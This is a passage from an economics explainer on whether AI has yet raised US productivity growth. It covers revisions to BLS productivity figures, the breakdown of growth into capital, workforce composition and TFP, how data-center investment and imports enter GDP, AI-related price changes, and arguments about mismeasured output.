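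Makridis and colleagues compare data on AI use from 2025 and 2026 with output data that end in 2024, so growth may have led to AI use instead of the other way round. Businesses that had grown quickly may have had more money to spend on AI, or may have hired younger staff who already used it. The researchers call their results descriptive, and they found no similar pattern when they used the Census Bureau's measure of AI use by industry.

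*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, also found faster productivity growth in industries that had adopted more AI. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the recent rise in American productivity, and differences in AI adoption explained little of that rise.

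## Reading national productivity figures since 2025

Output per hour at American nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. In manufacturing, it rose only 0.3%. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour across nonfarm businesses grew 2.1%, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

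An annual rate is how much something would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace, so productivity actually rose about 0.9% from the second quarter to the third. Unit labor costs, which are hourly pay divided by output per hour, fell at an annual rate of 0.7%. Hourly pay must therefore have grown at an annual rate of about 2.9%, a little more slowly than productivity.

Quarterly figures can change a great deal after publication.

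| Quarter | First estimate, annual rate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | – |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | – |

The bureau first estimated productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. Later in March it lowered the estimate to 1.8%, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026). Its estimate of output growth fell from 2.6% to 1.5%, while its estimate of hours didn't change. The next large revision was upward. The estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 1.4% in both August and September, according to Newsroom America, and 2.1% by November, according to a Chinese news brief, 金融界's *美国第三季度非农企业每小时产出按年率增3.6%，创一年来最快增速* (2026).

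The latest estimates for the four quarters average 2.1%, which matches the bureau's figure for the year. If a later revision cut third-quarter growth by a full percentage point, as happened with the last quarter of 2025, growth over the year would drop to about 1.8%.

Growth in the third quarter was the fastest in a year, but growth over 12 months has slowed. The 12-month rate was 2.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Q1 2026*, an analysis for the Productivity Institute's data lab (Fleming, 2026). Growth of 2.1% is close to the 2.0% average since 1987, and looks like a revival only compared with the weak years between 2007 and 2019, when growth averaged 1.5%.

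### What makes output per hour rise

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), published in March, gives the latest breakdown of labour productivity growth for the whole private nonfarm sector. The parts don't add up exactly to the total because of rounding.

| Percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Workforce composition | 0.3 | 0.4 |
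| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP growth almost halved in 2025, a year of record spending on AI. This makes AI unlikely to explain all of the recent growth, though TFP might have slowed even more without it. TFP also grew faster from 2000 to 2007 (1.3% a year) than it has since 2019 (1.0%).

The table has no row for the business cycle, which affects all three parts. Suppose demand for the report firm's work falls by 10%. The firm keeps its 100 writers because good ones are hard to replace, and they write 9,000 reports instead of 10,000. When demand recovers, output per worker rises by 11% with no change in the writers' skills or equipment, and the accounts would record that rise as TFP growth.

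Layoffs can raise productivity too. When people work fewer hours with the same machines, capital per hour rises. Less educated workers also tend to lose their jobs first, which raises the average education of those who remain. The bureau's composition measure rose 2.8% in 2020 for this reason, then fell 0.8% the next year as the economy reopened.

Immigration policy may now be having a similar effect. Suppose 90 workers each produce $100,000 a year and ten others, on farms and building sites, each produce $50,000. If five of the ten leave the country, average output per worker rises 2.5%, from $95,000 to about $97,400, even though total output falls. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* lists this among the reasons to doubt an AI boom. The bureau's composition measure rose only slightly in 2025, so the effect would have to come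 mainly from differences that age, education and sex don't capture, such as the industry people work in.

The 2025 split is also provisional, which matters for AI because the preliminary data put all business equipment in one group. The bureau tracks 90 types of capital for most years, but only six broad groups for the latest one. To give its owner a 10% return, a server that loses a fifth of its value each year has to earn about $300,000 a year per $1 million spent, while a crane that loses 5% a year has to earn only $150,000. A dollar of servers should therefore count as twice as much capital input as a dollar of cranes, but the preliminary figures don't fully reflect that difference. When the detailed data arrive, some of 2025's TFP growth may be reattributed to capital.

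### Wholesalers and Europeans

TFP rose in only seven of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to the opening of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release of November 20, 2026, carried by Targeted News Service. The count a year earlier was 13 of 21, according to the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). The two industry lists differ in length, so the comparison is rough, but gains clearly became less common. TFP for the whole economy can still grow if the industries that improve are large.

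Wholesalers sold 3.1% more in 2025 with 1.2% fewer hours of work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026). BEA's economists didn't class wholesale trade as AI-intensive, which is weak evidence against AI as the cause of the gain. However, computers had some of their largest effects in the 1990s in retailing, where they changed how shops managed their stock.

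Professional and technical services fit an AI explanation better. They account for most of the improvement in TFP's contribution to growth between the 2007–19 business cycle and 2019–24. But the later period began more than three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the spread of remote work.

Europe offers another comparison. The OECD (2026), in its yearly compendium of productivity indicators, reports GDP per hour for whole economies, including government.

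| Growth in GDP per hour | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| European Union | 0.2% | 1.4% |

America's lead over the European Union in productivity growth shrank from 2 percentage points in 2024 to 0.3 in 2025, while its companies were investing heavily in AI. The 2025 figures are early estimates, and the EU's strongest growth was in Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting distorts the data. Still, anyone who credits AI for America's strong growth in 2024 needs to explain why the lead then narrowed. The OECD mentions an ordinary cause that could apply on both sides of the Atlantic, which is that firms stopped holding on to idle staff.

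### How a data center enters GDP

AI has certainly affected GDP through the money companies spend on building it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, tracks this spending in the national accounts. American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025. Without information technology, business and residential investment would have fallen slightly in the first two.

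But most of the servers come from abroad. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, with $6 billion going to imported servers and $4 billion to American construction and equipment. Once the data center opens, the company sells $3 billion of computing a year to households.

| Billions of dollars | Year of construction | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +10 | 0 |
| Imports | −6 | 0 |
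| Computing sold to households | 0 | +3 |
| GDP | +4 | +3 |

Imports don't reduce what Americans produce. Statisticians subtract them because the $10 billion of investment includes $6 billion of things that Americans didn't make.

The investment adds to growth only while it is increasing. In the first year, GDP is $4 billion higher than it would have been without the data center. In the second, it is only $3 billion higher, so the project subtracts $1 billion from that year's growth. If companies build one identical data center every year, construction adds nothing to growth after the first year, and any further growth comes from the computing they sell.

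Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that services from the new data centers could soon add about as much to GDP as investment in the centers has so far, if customers keep the servers as busy as they are now and pay current prices. Sales to foreigners remain small. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, puts American exports of computer services, the category that includes foreigners' AI subscriptions and tokens, at about $22 billion a year.

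AI-related investment added 0.97 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to a St. Louis Fed study that O'Trakoun (2026) cites in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation*. In *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, also from the St. Louis Fed, Rubinton and Patro (2026) point out that this investment is already affecting GDP, but that economists still disagree about AI's effect on productivity.

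Fed economists estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. Axios' wording suggests that the 0.73 already accounts for imports, which would mean the spending added about 1.2 points before they were subtracted. If it doesn't, the net contribution was less than 0.3 points. AI-related goods made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff expect booms of this kind to worsen the trade balance for years.

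Jason Furman of Harvard, quoted in The Economist, estimated that spending on data centers and related investment produced about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without AI, the economy would have lost less growth than this figure suggests, because much of the spending went on imports, and some of the builders and engineers would have found other work.

Once the data center is running, it raises labour productivity without necessarily raising TFP. In an economy that produces $1,000 billion a year, its $3 billion of sales raise output per hour by 0.3%, because it employs almost nobody. The owner needs the whole $3 billion to cover $2 billion of depreciation and a 10% return on the $10 billion investment. In the growth accounts, the extra capital therefore explains the full 0.3% and TFP doesn't change.

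TFP rises if customers get more from the computing than they pay for it. If businesses rather than households bought the $3 billion of computing and used it to produce an extra $5 billion of goods with the same staff, GDP would rise by $5 billion. Capital would account for $3 billion and TFP for the other $2 billion, or 0.2%. If the servers stood idle, TFP would fall, because they would still count as an input.

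### Dearer chips and cheaper services

The construction boom has raised prices. O'Trakoun reports that producer prices for semiconductors and other electronic components rose by 26% in the year to April 2026, the largest increase since records began in 1984. Computer prices rose by 7.8% in the year to February, also a record. Data centers need a lot of electricity, and this demand has spread to electrical equipment such as switchgear, where price rises have reached double digits. Utilities that pay more for equipment will try to recover the cost from their customers.

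These increases complicate the GDP figures. Econbrowser's *AI Related Imports Flattens Out, Investment Decelerates* (2026) reports that import prices for computers rose about 15% faster than software prices over the past year, and warns against adding up components measured in an earlier year's prices. When relative prices change that much, the total depends on which year's prices are used as weights, as in the apples and oranges example.

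Meanwhile, AI may be lowering the prices of services whose providers use it, though the evidence from AI-intensive industries is weak. Overall inflation combines any such reductions with the jump in consumer software prices, which added just over 0.15 percentage points in the year to May. AI would roughly cancel that increase if it made services worth 15% of spending 1% cheaper than they would otherwise have been. A modest fall across many services is much harder to notice than a jump in one small category, even when both have the same effect on overall inflation.

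The price increases may be temporary, because chipmakers can build more factories. O'Trakoun also expects AI to start lowering inflation if the investment raises productivity. Prices could therefore rise for a time whether AI works well or the investment boom never pays off.

### Is AI already in the figures?

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. Fleming also sees a productivity revival, and estimates that trend growth reached 2.5% in early 2026, the strongest since the boom of 1997–2005. Fleming attributes an important part of the revival to technology companies, and thinks AI may have contributed. The trend comes from a statistical filter that smooths out short-term movements. Such filters are least reliable at the end of a series, where a few strong or weak quarters can shift the estimate.

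The most striking number for this side comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers. Output per worker there grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so its latest growth was 6 points above average. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, those 6 points would add 0.3 points to national growth.

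But the sector both makes and uses AI, and it owns many of the servers that run it. Opening a data center raises the sector's output per worker even if no one there works more efficiently. FRED Blog's comparison doesn't subtract capital's contribution, so it can't distinguish this effect from the gains Brynjolfsson has in mind.

Other economists attribute the productivity growth to ordinary causes. The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* names the rise in telework and in new businesses since 2020. The Economist cites San Francisco Fed research in which underlying productivity gains are close to zero once the effect of the investment boom is removed.

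The Economist also estimated what AI should have added, by multiplying the increase in the share of working hours that involve AI by the time it saves. That share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025, and studies at workplaces find average gains of 15–30%:

1.6% × 15% = 0.24%, and 1.6% × 30% = 0.48%

This gives 0.25–0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth over a year. The Economist thinks this estimate is too high, because workers may not make productive use of the time they save. Researchers also tend to test AI on jobs it suits.

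The method may give answers that are too low in future, because it measures use by the hours people spend with AI. The Economist notes that the newest models can do hours of work with little supervision. A writer who spends ten minutes briefing an AI agent and gets back a day's work is counted as using AI for ten minutes.

A third group of economists thinks it is too early to tell. Carpinelli and colleagues leave productivity out of their analysis because the effects are too new to assess reliably. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) expect better and cheaper technology first, then adoption and investment, and only then gains in national productivity. If they are right, the 2026 figures should show an investment boom without a clear rise in TFP, though the figures would look the same if no gain were coming.

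The likely size of AI's effect is another reason for this caution. Forecasts collected by the OECD range from Daron Acemoglu's 0.12 percentage points of extra American growth a year to as much as 1.3 points in some large rich economies. The March revision alone lowered growth over the year to the end of 2025 from 2.8% to 2.5%. An effect as small as Acemoglu's would be impossible to distinguish from such revisions for years, but one of 1.3 points should be easy to see.

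### How much would the statistics have to miss?

The remaining possibility is that AI has already raised output and the statistics don't record it. Better products at the same price, free chatbots and reorganized firms can all have this effect. But missing output does not by itself make growth look too slow. If m is the output that statisticians miss, as a share of what they record, then

true output = recorded output × (1 + m)

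and, when m is small,

true growth ≈ recorded growth + change in m

Missing output distorts measured GDP growth only when its share of total output changes. If the statistics omit 5% of output every year, measured GDP is always too low, but its growth rate is correct. If the missing share rises from 5% one year to 5.5% the next, measured growth is about half a percentage point too low.

The same rule applies to changes in growth. If m rises by half a point every year, measured growth is always half a point too low, but this constant error can't explain why growth speeds up or slows down. Aghion and colleagues estimate that American statistics had missed about that much growth from new products each year for decades. If AI is now raising growth in ways the statistics don't show, they must be missing more growth than they used to.

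Economists also debated whether measurement errors explained the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004. Some argued that the statistics missed the value of smartphones, search engines and other digital products. In *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf replied that statisticians had also mismeasured computers before 2004. The earlier errors lowered measured growth more than the later ones, because the United States then made more of its own computer hardware. Correcting both periods made the slowdown in labour productivity slightly worse.

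In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Syverson calculated that by 2015 the slowdown had reduced output by about $3 trillion a year, far more than any estimate of what people gained from the internet. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used the most digital technology.

Their arguments don't settle the question for AI, because the amount at issue is now much smaller. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so half a point of growth is about $155 billion. For the statistics to miss that much growth every year, uncounted output would have to rise by about $155 billion annually, reaching about $775 billion after five years.

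How much quality the price indexes would have to miss depends on how much of the economy AI improves:

missed quality gain per year = 0.5% ÷ share of GDP affected

| Products that AI improves, as a share of GDP | Missed quality gain needed each year |
|---|---|
| 0.7% (consumer software) | 71% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 1% |

Consumer software alone can't plausibly account for half a percentage point. A 2.5% gain across a fifth of the economy sounds more reasonable, but it would have to happen every year, on top of whatever the indexes already missed. The customer support trials found only small gains in quality, and introducing a tool produces such a gain only once, so later models would have to keep producing new ones.

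The shares in the table also cover only products sold to final buyers, because errors in the prices of intermediate inputs cancel out of GDP. Much of AI's work today, such as writing code and drafting contracts, is for other businesses.

Syverson's comparison with consumer surplus can be repeated for chatbots. The estimated surplus that American adults get from them grew by $56 billion in the eight months to March 2026, an annual pace of $84 billion, or almost 0.3% of GDP. Economists who count this surplus as missing output can therefore explain a good part of the half point with chatbots alone, whereas nobody could explain a similar share of the $3 trillion with the internet. But GDP isn't meant to include consumer surplus, and individual valuations fell later in 2026.

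Reorganization inside firms could hide growth as well. WIPO's figures imply that American spending on organizational capital is about 5.5% of GDP and has grown by 5.2% a year. With GDP growing at about 2.6%, counting this spending as output would add about 0.14 percentage points to growth. To add half a point, the spending would have to grow by about 12% a year. Firms that are rebuilding their work around AI might be increasing it that fast, but no one has measured this.

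Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf's argument still applies to imported servers. If price indexes miss some of the improvement in AI chips, the accounts understate real investment and real imports by similar amounts, so measured GDP is about right. The accounts then also understate the country's stock of computing power, and some of the growth they attribute to TFP comes from better servers.

At least one measurement error has clearly grown. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's unrecorded exports lowered measured American growth by about 0.3 percentage points in a year, though this error is unrelated to product quality or to how firms use AI.

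Errors in counting hours worked can push measured productivity the other way. Fleming points out that the payroll records used to correct the official job counts leave out many unauthorized immigrants who are still working, and that this gap may have grown in 2024 and 2025. If the statistics missed 1.5% of hours worked, up from 1% a year earlier, productivity growth would look about half a percentage point faster than it was.
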